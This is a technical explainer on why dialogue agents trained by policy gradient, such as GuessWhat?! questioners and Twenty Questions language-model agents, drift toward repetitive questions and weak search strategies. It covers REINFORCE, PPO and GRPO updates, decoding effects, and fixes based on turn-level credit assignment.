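# Why dialogue agents trained by policy gradient settle on simple utterances and poor strategies

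## How a dialogue agent is trained by reward

A dialogue agent is a program that holds a conversation, either to chat or to complete a task, such as finding an object in a picture. Developers usually train one in two rounds. In the first, they train it to imitate people by adjusting it until it gives high probability to the words in a large collection of written human conversations. This produces the supervised model. In the second round, called reinforcement learning, they let the agent converse, score each conversation, and adjust the agent so that high-scoring conversations become more likely. Reinforcement learning treats the agent as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next word, given the conversation so far. Developers usually use policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled outputs that received more reward than expected and lower the probability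 of the rest.

Dull conversation was one of the first problems researchers hoped to fix with this second round of training. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, started from chatbots trained on roughly 80 million pairs drawn from film and television subtitles. Such chatbots tended to reply "I don't know" to any input, because the phrase is frequent in the data and fits almost any context. Two of them talking to each other could repeat "See you later" endlessly. Li and colleagues had two agents talk for up to five turns and scored each utterance with three hand-written rewards. The first was higher when the utterance was unlikely to draw a reply from a list of eight dull phrases. The second penalised similarity to the same agent's previous turn. The third, with half the total weight, measured how well the utterance and the preceding turns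 predicted each other.

The new agent's simulated conversations ran for 4.48 turns on average before turning dull or repetitive, compared with 2.68 for the supervised model, and the ratio of distinct words to all words rose from 0.0062 to 0.017. Human judges preferred the new agent's five-turn conversations to those of an intermediate model in 72 percent of comparisons and preferred the intermediate model's in 12 percent. On single replies, the two were nearly level, at 40 percent to 36 percent. Some conversations were still repetitive, with the agents asking each other's name and age over and over.

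Two years later, Zhao and Tresp (2018) made the opposite complaint in *Learning Goal-Oriented Visual Dialog via Tempered Policy Gradient*, writing that policy-based dialogue agents "often end up focusing on simple utterances and suboptimal policies". They used the same family of updates as Li and colleagues but rewarded only winning a guessing game, whereas Li and colleagues had included variety in the reward. The starting points also differed. Li and colleagues avoided starting from the plain supervised model because they expected its dull samples to give the agent too little variety to learn from. They first trained the agent to produce replies with high mutual information, meaning replies tied closely to what came before.

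### The guessing game and its three models

The game is GuessWhat?!, which de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues introduced in *GuessWhat?!* (2016) as a test for agents that talk about what they see. Two players look at the same picture. The game secretly assigns an object in the picture to one player, the oracle. The other player, the questioner, asks yes-or-no questions, which the oracle answers with yes, no or not applicable. When the questioner is ready to guess, the game reveals the list of objects and the questioner picks one. In one human game, the questioner asks whether the object is a person (no), something worn or held (yes), a snowboard (yes), the red one (no), and the one held by the person in blue (yes).

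De Vries and colleagues collected about 155,000 such dialogues from paid online workers, on about 67,000 photographs with three to twenty objects each. The version used for training agents has a vocabulary of about 4,900 words. People asked 5.2 questions on average and found the object in 84.6 percent of the dialogues. Another 7 percent ended without a guess.

The game also has a known ideal strategy, which makes it useful for judging how well an agent conducts a dialogue. The strategy is to eliminate half of the remaining objects with each question. Five such questions are enough for twenty objects, while naming the objects one by one could take nineteen. De Vries and colleagues found that the number of questions human players ask grows with the number of objects, faster than halving would require but more slowly than listing would.

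To automate the game, the researchers split the questioner's job in two, which gives three models with quite different inputs:

- The question generator receives the picture, as a list of features computed by an image-recognition network, and all earlier questions and answers. It writes the next question word by word.
- The Oracle receives the current question, the category of the target ("cow", say) and eight numbers for the position and size of the box around it. It gets neither the picture nor the earlier questions.
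- The Guesser receives the finished dialogue and, for every candidate object, the category and the same eight numbers. It picks an object.

Only the question generator receives the image, because in tests, adding image features slightly raised the Oracle's error rate and did not improve the Guesser. Both the Oracle and the Guesser make many mistakes. In the versions trained for *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (Strub, de Vries and colleagues, 2017), the Oracle gave the wrong answer to 21.5 percent of questions written by humans, and the Guesser picked the wrong object after 36.2 percent of human dialogues.

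### Training step by step

Strub and colleagues were the first to train the question generator by reward, and most later work on the game builds on their procedure.

1. Train all three models separately on the human dialogues. For the question generator this means raising the probability of each word the human questioner wrote.
2. Freeze the Oracle and the Guesser. From here on only the question generator changes.
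3. Let the models play. The program takes a training picture and chooses one of its objects at random as the target. The question generator samples a question, the Oracle answers, and so on, until the question generator emits a stop symbol or reaches eight questions. A question may have at most twelve words.
4. Pay a terminal reward: 1 if the Guesser picks the target, 0 otherwise. Human players lost a little for every question they asked; the question generator does not.
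5. Update the question generator by REINFORCE, then play again. Strub and colleagues used batches of 64 games and went through the training pictures 80 times.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method. For one game, and without any discount for rewards that arrive late, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r - b_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x_t)$$

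Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the question generator, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size (0.001 here). The index $t$ counts the words the question generator has produced, from 1 to $T$, across all the questions of the game. The word sampled at position $t$ is $w_t$, and the input at that position is $x_t$, which consists of the picture, the earlier questions and answers, and the beginning of the current question. Theqantity $\pi_\theta(w_t \mid x_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that word, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x_t)$ is the direction to move $\theta$ that increases the logarithm of this probability fastest. The reward is $r$, and the baseline $b_t$ is the reward expected at that point.

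Suppose the baseline is 0.4 throughout a game. If the Guesser finds the target, training raises the probability of every word in the dialogue with weight 0.6, and if it fails, training lowers the probability of every word with weight 0.4. A pointless question in a successful game is therefore reinforced with the same weight as the question that singled out the target. Strub and colleagues computed the baseline with a small extra network that predicts the reward from the question generator's internal state, so their baseline can vary from word to word. Zhao and Tresp used the running average of the success rate, which is the same for all words in a game.

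The logarithm is there for a practical reason, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $\tau$ runs over all possible dialogues, $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of a dialogue and $R(\tau)$ its reward. No one can sum over all dialogues, and the gradient $\sum_\tau R(\tau) \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$ is not an average that sampling could estimate. But $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, and substituting this gives

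$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

which is an average over dialogues that the policy itself produces. Playing a batch of games therefore estimates it. The logarithm also turns the probability of a dialogue into a sum, with one term per word plus terms for the Oracle's answers. The Oracle's terms drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$, so the method needs no access to the inner workings of the Oracle or the Guesser. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the word just chosen, and a good one makes individual updates less noisy.

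Training by reward requires a policy that already produces sensible questions some of the time. A vocabulary of 4,900 words and a limit of twelve words per question allow about $10^{44}$ different strings, so a random policy would almost never produce a sensible one. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) addressed the same problem in translation, summarisation and image captioning by starting with imitation and gradually switching to REINFORCE. In GuessWhat?! a random policy would still collect some reward, since blind guessing finds the target in about 17 percent of games. But that reward would be almost unrelated to the words, so the update could not use it to improve the questions. Imitation therefore has to come first, and the first games that reward training learns from reflect whatever habits the supervised model has picked up.

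On unseen pictures, the procedure raised the success rate from about 38 to 52 percent of games, or from 45 to 62 percent of the human score. Meanwhile, the question generator's working vocabulary fell by more than half.

### Entropy, temperature and ways of producing text

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. For a choice among words with probabilities $p(w)$, it is $H = -\sum_w p(w) \log p(w)$, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the general form of this formula. A policy that begins half its questions with one word and half with another has an entropy of 1 bit at the first word. If the split is 99 to 1, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Developers now track entropy during training as a warning sign. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188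 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring.

Temperature changes the spread of the word probabilities without retraining the model. In Zhao and Tresp's notation, a temperature $\tau$ (unrelated to the $\tau$ above) replaces each probability $p(w)$ by $p(w)^{1/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5. To remedy simple utterances, Zhao and Tresp varied the temperature during reward training so that the agent would try less probable words.

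A policy only supplies probabilities, and something still has to turn them into text. There are three common ways:

- Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. If "person" has probability 0.5 after "Is it a", about half of the questions that begin this way continue with "person".
- Greedy choice always takes the most probable next word. If "person" has 0.5 and every other word has less, all of those questions continue with "person".
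- Beam search keeps several unfinished sentences at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Suppose that after "Is it" the word "a" has probability 0.6 and "in" has 0.4, that "person" follows "a" with probability 0.4, and that "front" follows "in" with probability 0.9. Greedy choice produces "Is it a person" (0.24), and a beam of two finds "Is it in front" (0.36).

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a temperature of 1 is plain sampling and a temperature close to 0 amounts to greedy choice.

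An agent has to sample its questions during reward training, because if it always asked the same one, it could never find out whether another does better. Testing can use other decoding methods, and the choice can change the result considerably. On unseen pictures, the supervised model of Strub and colleagues reached 53.0 percent of the human score with beam search and 45.0 percent with sampling. After training with REINFORCE, sampling did best at 62.0 percent, followed by greedy choice at 57.5 percent and beam search at 53.2 percent. Zhao and Tresp tested with greedy choice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists repetitive, generic text as a drawback of that method. Repetitive output in a test therefore does not by itself prove that the policy has lost its alternatives, since the decoding method may be hiding them.

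### From REINFORCE to PPO and GRPO

Few developers now train language models with plain REINFORCE. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) names PPO and GRPO as the primary methods in use. Both are based on the REINFORCE update (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, 2026).

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO keeps the product of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ and the reward minus a baseline, called the advantage, but adds a way to use the same samples for several updates. Repeating the plain update on old samples often moves the policy destructively far, so PPO tracks the ratio of a word's new probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once a word with a positive advantage has become, say,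 20 percent more likely, the objective gives no further incentive to raise its probability. Likewise, once a word with a negative advantage has become 20 percent less likely, there is no further incentive to lower it. Developers can also add an entropy bonus, a small term in the objective that favors keeping the distribution spread out.

In language models, the baseline for PPO usually comes from a second network about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), doesn't need this network. It samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that project, and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 16 of 64 answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, each right answer has an advantage of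 about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 64 get the same reward, the advantages are zero. GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the probabilities of a reference model, typically the supervised model. In its basic form, GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, much as all the questions in a won game of GuessWhat?! get the same reward.

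## What the simplified dialogues look like

Zhao and Tresp's complaint about simple utterances and suboptimal policies covers three symptoms. An agent may use a small vocabulary, repeat a question within a dialogue, or ask a question that barely narrows the search when a better one is available. These symptoms can occur separately. A player who asks "is it a person?", "is it on the left?" and "is it at the top?" uses only nine different words but may halve the candidates each time. Naming every object in the picture one by one avoids repeating a question but is still a slow way to search.

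### Fewer words and more wins

Strub and colleagues counted the different words their question generator used on the test pictures. Sampling from the supervised model gave 2,893 words, and sampling from the agent trained with REINFORCE gave 1,194. Beam search, apparently on the supervised model, gave 512. The REINFORCE agent's questions were also shorter, averaging 4.0 tokens (words or punctuation marks), compared with 7.1 for the supervised model under beam search.

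Both comparisons have minor flaws. The length comparison mixes the effect of training with that of beam search, and the vocabulary comparison doesn't account for how much text each model wrote. The trained agent stopped after 4.1 questions on average, or about 16 tokens per game, and a shorter text contains fewer different words.

In one of the printed games, the trained agent asks whether the target is a person, then asks "Is a glove?", "Is an umbrella?", "Is in the middle?", "On a person?" and "is it on on far right?". Only the last question gets a yes, and the Guesser correctly picks a red chair. The agent's grammar has decayed, but the reward doesn't penalize this because it depends only on the guess. On the same picture, the supervised model asks "Is it a ball?" four times in a row, gets a no each time, and loses. In another game, the trained agent asks only "Is it a suitcase?" and "Is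 it in the left side?". It stops after getting two yeses, and the Guesser picks the wrong bag. Strub and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes stopped too early, especially when a picture held many objects of the same kind.

Success rose anyway, though the reported figures have changed. The trained agent won 52.3 percent of all games with sampling in the first version of the paper and 53.3 percent in the published version. Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond task success*, note that the latter figure was later marked as obsolete on the project's code page and replaced with 56.5 percent for sampling and 58.4 percent for greedy choice. When they ran the code themselves, they got about 56 percent with sampling and similar or worse results with the other methods.

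### Counting repeats and question types

Shekhar and colleagues wanted to know whether agents with similar success rates also talk alike. They compared four:

- The separate supervised model is their own version of the original design, with a question generator and a Guesser that learn independently from human dialogues.
- The joint supervised model also learns from human dialogues, but its question generator and Guesser share one network that summarises the picture and the dialogue so far.
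- The cooperative model starts as the joint one and then plays new games against the Oracle. The Guesser and the shared network learn from these games. In every fifth round of training, the question generator goes back to imitating human questions. Its words never receive a reward.
- The REINFORCE agent is the trained model that Strub and colleagues released.

The language measures come from games with eight questions on the test pictures.

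| | Separate supervised | Joint supervised | Cooperative | REINFORCE | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with 5 questions (%) | 41.2 | 47.8 | 53.7 | 56.2 | – |
| Success with 8 questions (%) | 40.7 | 49.7 | 58.4 | 56.3 | – |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.030 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.073 | 0.731 |
| Unique questions (%) | 1.60 | 13.61 | 14.15 | 1.04 | 47.89 |
| Games with a question repeated word for word (%) | 93.50 | 55.80 | 52.19 | 96.47 | – |

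The values in the third row make sense only as percentages, not fractions, because the test set has roughly 23,000 human games, and a vocabulary of a few thousand words could not make up 73 percent of that much text.

With eight questions, the cooperative model and the REINFORCE agent differ by only 2.1 points in success, but their language is very different. The REINFORCE agent repeats a question in nearly every game, and about one percent of its questions are unique. If it played each test game once, it asked fewer than 2,000 different questions across some 23,000 games. The two joint models' questions are far more varied, but both models still repeat a question in more than half of their games.

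However, these agents differ in more than reward training. The REINFORCE agent is based on the separate design, and the separate supervised model already repeats a question in 93.5 percent of its games. The REINFORCE agent also has a higher share of different words than that supervised model, whereas Strub and colleagues found the reverse. Decoding may explain the discrepancy, since Shekhar and colleagues sampled the REINFORCE agent's words and found that greedy choice and beam search shrink its vocabulary.

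The researchers also sorted the questions by type, using lists of keywords taken from the human dialogues. A question can belong to more than one type. For example, "is it the white one on the left?" is about both colour and location.

| Share of questions (%) | Separate supervised | Joint supervised | Cooperative | REINFORCE | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category ("is it a vehicle?") | 19.6 | 12.38 | 12.58 | 14.00 | 14.51 |
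| Kind of object ("is it a donut?") | 29.4 | 35.70 | 33.92 | 9.99 | 23.61 |
| Location | 47.25 | 37.09 | 38.54 | 74.80 | 40.00 |
| Colour | 2.75 | 13.00 | 12.51 | 0.12 | 15.50 |
| Action | 1.34 | 7.97 | 7.60 | 0.66 | 7.59 |
| Size | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.024 | 1.38 |
| Shape | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Texture | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.013 | 0.89 |
| Not classified | 1.12 | 5.28 | 5.90 | 0.49 | 8.60 |

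Three quarters of the REINFORCE agent's questions are about location. Only about one in 800 is about colour, compared with almost one in six for humans. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, measures how far each model's mix of questions is from the human mix. It is 0.396 for the REINFORCE agent, 0.042 for the joint supervised model and 0.038 for the cooperative one. It is 0.953 for the separate supervised model, so the REINFORCE agent's mix is closer to the human one than that of the supervised design it came from.

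The REINFORCE agent also asks its questions in a sensible order. After a yes to a question about the kind of object, it moves on to an attribute such as colour or location 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.7 percent for humans and 61 to 68 percent for the other three models. Its opening is more rigid, asking first about a broad category in 84 percent of games, compared with about 70 percent for the other models and 52 percent for humans.

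### The doughnut game

In one game that Shekhar and colleagues print, the REINFORCE agent starts well but wastes most of its later questions on repetition. The target is one of several doughnuts. The agent asks "is it food?" (yes), "is it a donut?" (yes) and "is it in left?" (no). It then asks "is it in top?" four times in a row and "is it top?" once, gets a yes each time, and loses.

Information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the target once a question is answered, makes the waste measurable. If all remaining candidates are equally likely, a fraction $p$ of them would get a yes, and the answers are truthful, the gain in bits is

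$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Suppose four doughnuts remain after the first "is it in top?". A question that splits them two and two gains 1 bit, and a question that singles out one gains 0.81 bits. Asking "is it in top?" again gains nothing, because all four would get a yes ($p = 1$). Repeating the question doesn't help correct the real Oracle's mistakes either, because the Oracle receives only the current question and the target's category and position, all of which are unchanged. The agent therefore used half of its eight questions to ask for something it had already been told.

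The cooperative model won the same game. It established that the target was a doughnut on the right and then asked, among other things, whether it had pink icing (no), whether it touched the doughnut with the sprinkles (yes) and whether it was the third doughnut (yes). The human player also won after a poor start, asking about cereal, pink frosting and cookies before checking whether the target was a doughnut.

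### When simple play is poor play

Simple language is not in itself a fault. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that a reduced vocabulary and simple sentences may be an efficient way to succeed at the game. The Oracle's input includes the target's location but not its colour, so an agent that replaces colour questions with location questions may earn more reward. Calling its strategy suboptimal requires identifying another that earns more reward and that the agent could carry out with the same partners and number of questions.

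Human success is a misleading yardstick for the REINFORCE agent. Strub and colleagues report that people won 84.4 percent of their games, 32 points more than the first version of the agent, but these players got their answers from other people and made their own guesses. The automated Guesser, given complete human dialogues with human answers, found the target only 63.8 percent of the time. The agent is 11.5 points below that figure, and some of this gap must come from the Oracle's wrong answers.

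The results from the cooperative model are also inconclusive. It beats the REINFORCE agent by 2.1 points with eight questions but loses by 2.5 points with five. It uses a different image network and a Guesser trained on its own dialogues, so the differences in score may not be due to better questions.

The effect of extra questions is more informative. Going from five questions to eight raises the cooperative model's success by 4.7 points and the REINFORCE agent's by 0.1. Three well-chosen questions with truthful answers could cut the number of candidates to an eighth, and they should help even with an unreliable Oracle. The REINFORCE agent gains almost nothing from them, which is consistent with the doughnut game, where the last four questions were repeats. This is decent evidence that its strategy is poor later in the dialogue, but it doesn't show how much better the agent could have done.

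### The same symptoms in language models

The GuessWhat?! agents of 2017 to 2019 were small networks with a small vocabulary. Today's language models don't have that limit, but in a 2026 test they still chose worse questions than a simple program did. The test, *AFFORDANCE20Q*, is based on Twenty Questions and the physical properties of objects. It gathered 373,060 yes-or-no questions from various language models, and the 20 most frequent questions made up only 10.2 percent of them. The program, which chose questions purely to narrow the search, found the object in 51.2 percent of games, more than any of the language models.

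An agent can also ask good questions and still fail. In the Twenty Questions games of *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), more informative questions generally raised accuracy, but a model also had to combine the answers into a correct final guess. Most of the uncertainty disappeared in the early turns, when models asked about broad categories. Many made less progress later, when they had to make finer distinctions. A question that perfectly halves the remaining candidates removes one bit of uncertainty at any stage of the game, so having fewer candidates left does not by itself explain the slowdown.

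Those two tests examine finished models and do not isolate the effect of reward training. *RAGEN* (2025) follows agents during training, on tasks such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a choice between options with uncertain payoffs. Agents trained with PPO or GRPO improved at first and then often collapsed, sooner with GRPO. In the choice task, their written reasoning started out varied but became repetitive and deterministic, a pattern the researchers named the "Echo Trap".

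A year later, *RAGEN-2* (2026) described a form of collapse that is harder to notice, in which an agent writes nearly the same text whatever the situation. The paper separates two quantities that together make up the total entropy of the agent's output:

$$H(Z) = H(Z \mid X) + I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $Z$ the agent's reasoning. $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how varied the agent's output is for a given input, and the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the output depends on the input. A GuessWhat?! agent that picks its first question at random from four stock questions, whatever the picture, has an entropy of 2 bits for every picture but zero mutual information. A developer who tracks only the entropy for each input would see healthy variety and miss that the agent ignores the picture.

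Word-for-word repetition, at least, seems fixable. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small language models to play Twenty Questions. They rewarded the models for finding the secret word, penalized them for every repeated question, and applied a small penalty for every turn. The share of repeated questions fell during training, even with ordinary GRPO.

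The agent trained with ordinary GRPO still chose its questions poorly. In a game about guessing a city, it established that the city was in India and then went through the states one at a time. After the agent had tried four states, the answerer volunteered that the city was in central India, near the river Kshipra. The agent then asked about Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Punjab, Rajasthan and Haryana before it reached Madhya Pradesh, and needed 16 questions in all. The supervised model also needed 16 and tried much the same states, so reward training had not created the habit. Auzina and colleagues trained another agent with an added reward for each question that raised the probability it gave to the right answer, and that agent needed nine questions. In a simulated customer-service call about a vibrating car, the ordinary GRPO agent asked about one car model after another and used up its 20 questions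 without finding the worn engine mount.

*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) measured such wasted questions directly. Its agent, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has to find a secret number by asking about properties such as parity, divisibility and range. After each answer, a program can list the numbers that are still possible. Training with GRPO, using one score for the whole dialogue, raised the success rate from 8.0 to 14.7 percent, but the share of questions that eliminated no candidate (leaving out plain repeats) stayed at about 39 percent. Nath and colleagues call this stale information seeking, meaning that the agent asks questions that would have been reasonable at the start but that earlier answers have made useless.

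The next experiment kept the same model and reward function and changed only how credit was divided, so that each question was judged by the progress made in its own turn. Success rose to 45.3 percent, and the share of useless questions fell to 18.6 percent. GuessWhat?! lacked this comparison. The same network, facing the same partner, could carry out a much better strategy, so the strategy that ordinary GRPO had settled on was suboptimal in the strict sense.

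*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps with PPO. In one task, the agent has to work out a user's preferences by asking which of two items the user likes better, based on a few attributes. If one item is better on every attribute, the answer is known in advance, so the question is as useless as a repeat. Training on the final result alone raised the reward, but the informativeness of the questions stagnated or declined. Also rewarding the agent for asking informative questions and making good use of the answers changed the outcome considerably.

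| Success rate (%) | Before reward training | One score for the whole dialogue | With credit for single turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing (Nath and colleagues) | 8.0 | 14.7 | 45.3 |
| Twenty Questions, larger model (Auzina and colleagues) | 13.3 | 24.4 | 33.7 |
| Preferences on three attributes (Zou and colleagues) | 10.0 | 18.3 | 80.3 |
| Hard troubleshooting (Zou and colleagues) | 13.3 | 21.3 | 42.3 |

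The methods in the last column often use information that the plain reward does not contain, so the table is not a fair comparison of training methods. It does show that these models were capable of playing better.

Zou and colleagues also tested how much an agent's success depended on the conversation. In a medical task, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses an answer to a clinical question. When the researchers replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown", accuracy fell from 41.25 to 30.5 percent before reward training and from 61.0 to 55.5 percent after it, about half as large a drop. The trained agent also stuck more closely to its first judgement. Since it gained less from the patient's answers, most of its improvement must have come from making better use of what it knew before asking anything.

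## Repetition that was there before reward training

In GuessWhat?!, the older supervised design that Shekhar and colleagues tested already repeated a question in 93.5 percent of games before any training by reward, compared with 96.47 percent for the REINFORCE agent. *Ask No More* (Shekhar, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2018) tested a purely supervised agent that asked ten questions per game. The agent repeated a question in 98.07 percent of games, and on average 45.74 percent of its questions in a game were repeats. Some of these may be legitimate, since "is it the one on the left?" can refer to a different group of objects the second time. But the agent also repeated questions that name an object, such as "is it a dog?", in 44.88 percent of games.

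The people whose dialogues these agents imitated rarely repeated a question. *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (Testoni and Bernardi, 2021) reports a repeated question in 0.8 percent of human games, so the agents' habit can't come directly from the data.

### How imitation leads to repetition

Supervised training minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the word the human wrote. In a situation the network can recognise, this average is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the human frequencies. When it can't tell several situations apart, it does best by using their combined frequencies. A question that fits almost any picture, such as "is it a person?", then gets a high probability everywhere, while a question about pink icing gets one only if the network has recognised the icing.

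Decoding can make a model always ask a question that only a minority of people ask. Suppose 10 percent of human players ask "is it on the left?" at some point in the game, and the rest ask ninety different questions, one percent each. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will still ask about the left in every game if it always picks the most probable question. If the answer barely changes the network's internal state, the same question will still be the most probable on the next turn.

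Language models also repeated themselves when generating ordinary text. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that when a model always chose the most probable next word, a method called greedy decoding, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. Repetition makes further repetition more likely, because words that have already occurred gradually become more probable. *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) attributes this to likelihood training and notes that even the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 repeated itself heavily under greedy decoding.

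The evidence is mixed on whether beam search, which searches more widely for probable text, makes repetition worse. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) had a model continue 50-token openings with a beam of ten and found far more back-to-back repetition of sentences than in human text. In translation, however, *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) found the most repetition with a beam of one, which is greedy choice, and less with wider beams. Free continuation is probably the closer comparison for GuessWhat?!, because a picture constrains the next question much less than a source sentence constrains its translation.

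Beam search also failed to end the dialogue in this game. Strub and colleagues suspected that the way it scores candidates was the cause. Every extra word lowers a sentence's probability, so their version averaged the log-probability over the words to avoid favouring short questions. Suppose the stop symbol has a probability of 0.2, and the five tokens of "is it a person?" have probabilities of 0.75, 0.98, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.99. The whole question has a probability of 0.11, lower than that of stopping. But its average per token (the geometric mean) is 0.64, so beam search asks the question. Almost every question in the game begins with the predictable words "is it", which raise the average each time.

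An agent that doesn't stop has to fill its remaining turns. *Ask No More* added a small network that decides after each answer whether to ask again or guess. The better of its two versions for this purpose asked 6.7 questions on average instead of ten. The share of games with a repeat fell to 74.66 percent and the share of repeats within a game to 23.34 percent, while success stayed at about 40 percent. Fewer questions mean fewer chances to repeat one, so this doesn't show that the questions themselves improved. The number of questions also matters when interpreting the REINFORCE agent's 96.47 percent, which comes from games with eight questions. The original agent stopped after about four, but according to the code page for the corrected version, the question generator no longer learned to stop, so some of its repeats may be padding.

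The supervised model also learns only to continue human dialogues, but during play it has to continue its own, including any repeats and odd answers. Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *Overprotective Training Environments Fall Short at Testing Time*, tested whether this mismatch matters. They had the joint supervised model play the training games against the Oracle, replaced half of the human dialogues with the resulting dialogues, and trained a new copy by imitation alone. In test games with five questions, the share containing a repeat fell from 36.8 to 22.5 percent, and the success rate rose from 46.3 to 48.1 percent.

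Only the machine-written dialogues contained repeats, so the new copy saw more repetition in training than the old copy, yet it produced less. This makes sense if the old copy repeated itself because it had never learned to continue a flawed dialogue. However, the new copy also asked fewer questions that were absent from the training data, and training on machine-written dialogues alone caused a large drop in success.

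### How decoding changes the verdict

A fair comparison uses the same decoding before and after reward training. Strub and colleagues sampled from the model both times and found that its vocabulary shrank by more than half. Someone who compared the sampled REINFORCE agent with the supervised model under beam search, which used 512 words, would conclude instead that reward training had more than doubled the vocabulary.

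The success rates depend just as much on the decoding method. Reward training added 17 points of the human score with sampling but only 0.2 with beam search. Switching the supervised model from sampling to beam search added 8 points without any reward. Part of the gain from reward training may therefore come from making the policy choose its most probable questions more consistently, which a decoding method can also do without changing the model. This can't explain the whole gain, because the REINFORCE agent with sampling beat the supervised model under every decoding method.

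The repetition rates of 93.5 and 96.47 percent are harder to compare. Shekhar and colleagues sampled the REINFORCE agent's words but don't state how they decoded the supervised model's. If they used greedy decoding for the supervised model, the comparison understates the effect of reward training. The two agents also had different training histories, although they share a design.

The measure also has little room to rise. A game with one repeated question counts the same as a game in which the agent asks "is it in top?" four times. The share of games without any repeat fell by almost half, from 6.5 to 3.53 percent, but these figures do not show whether the number of repeats per game also rose.

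### Repetition in an image-guessing game

Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, made a better-matched comparison in a related game, GuessWhich. The questioner sees only a one-line description of a hidden picture and asks an answerer, who can see it, ten questions. These can be open questions such as "what color is the car?". After each answer, the questioner predicts the image-recognition features of the hidden picture. The reward for round $t$ is the improvement in that prediction:

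$$r_t = \lVert y - \hat{y}_{t-1} \rVert_2^2 - \lVert y - \hat{y}_t \rVert_2^2$$

Here $y$ stands for the true features and $\hat{y}_t$ for the prediction after round $t$. Both players first imitate human dialogues and then learn from this reward by REINFORCE. They switch gradually, so imitation covers the first nine rounds of each dialogue at the start and only the first four later.

Murahari and colleagues compared four questioners, all with a beam of five. Two of them had an additional penalty for repetition.

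| | Different questions per ten-round dialogue | Questions absent from the training data | Overlap between questions in a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6.57 | 51 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE | 6.70 | 71 | 0.58 |
| Supervised, with penalty | 7.45 | 146 | 0.51 |
| REINFORCE, with penalty | 8.19 | 449 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, reward training made almost no difference to repetition. More than three of the ten questions were repeats both before and after it. This is good evidence that the repetition came from earlier training, but only for a reward that arrives after every round, whereas GuessWhat?! gives one only at the end.

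After each round, the questioner condenses the dialogue into a list of numbers, its state $s_t$, and generates the next question from it. In the REINFORCE agent, successive states were very similar and became more so as the dialogue went on, which likely caused the repetition. Similar states lead to the same question, the same question gets the same answer, and that answer makes the next state even more similar.

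To break this loop, Murahari and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards a change in the state:

$$d_t = \Big|\, \lVert s_t \rVert_2 - \lVert s_{t-1} \rVert_2 \,\Big|$$

The symbol $\lVert s \rVert_2$ means the length of the state vector, so $d_t$ is the change in length from one round to the next. A change below 0.1 adds $d_t^2/2$ to the score, and a larger one adds $d_t/10 - 0.005$. For example, a change of 0.05 adds 0.00125, and a change of 0.5 adds 0.045. Training maximises the sum of these amounts from the second round to the last, together with the usual objective. The researchers call this a penalty because states of similar length add little to the score.

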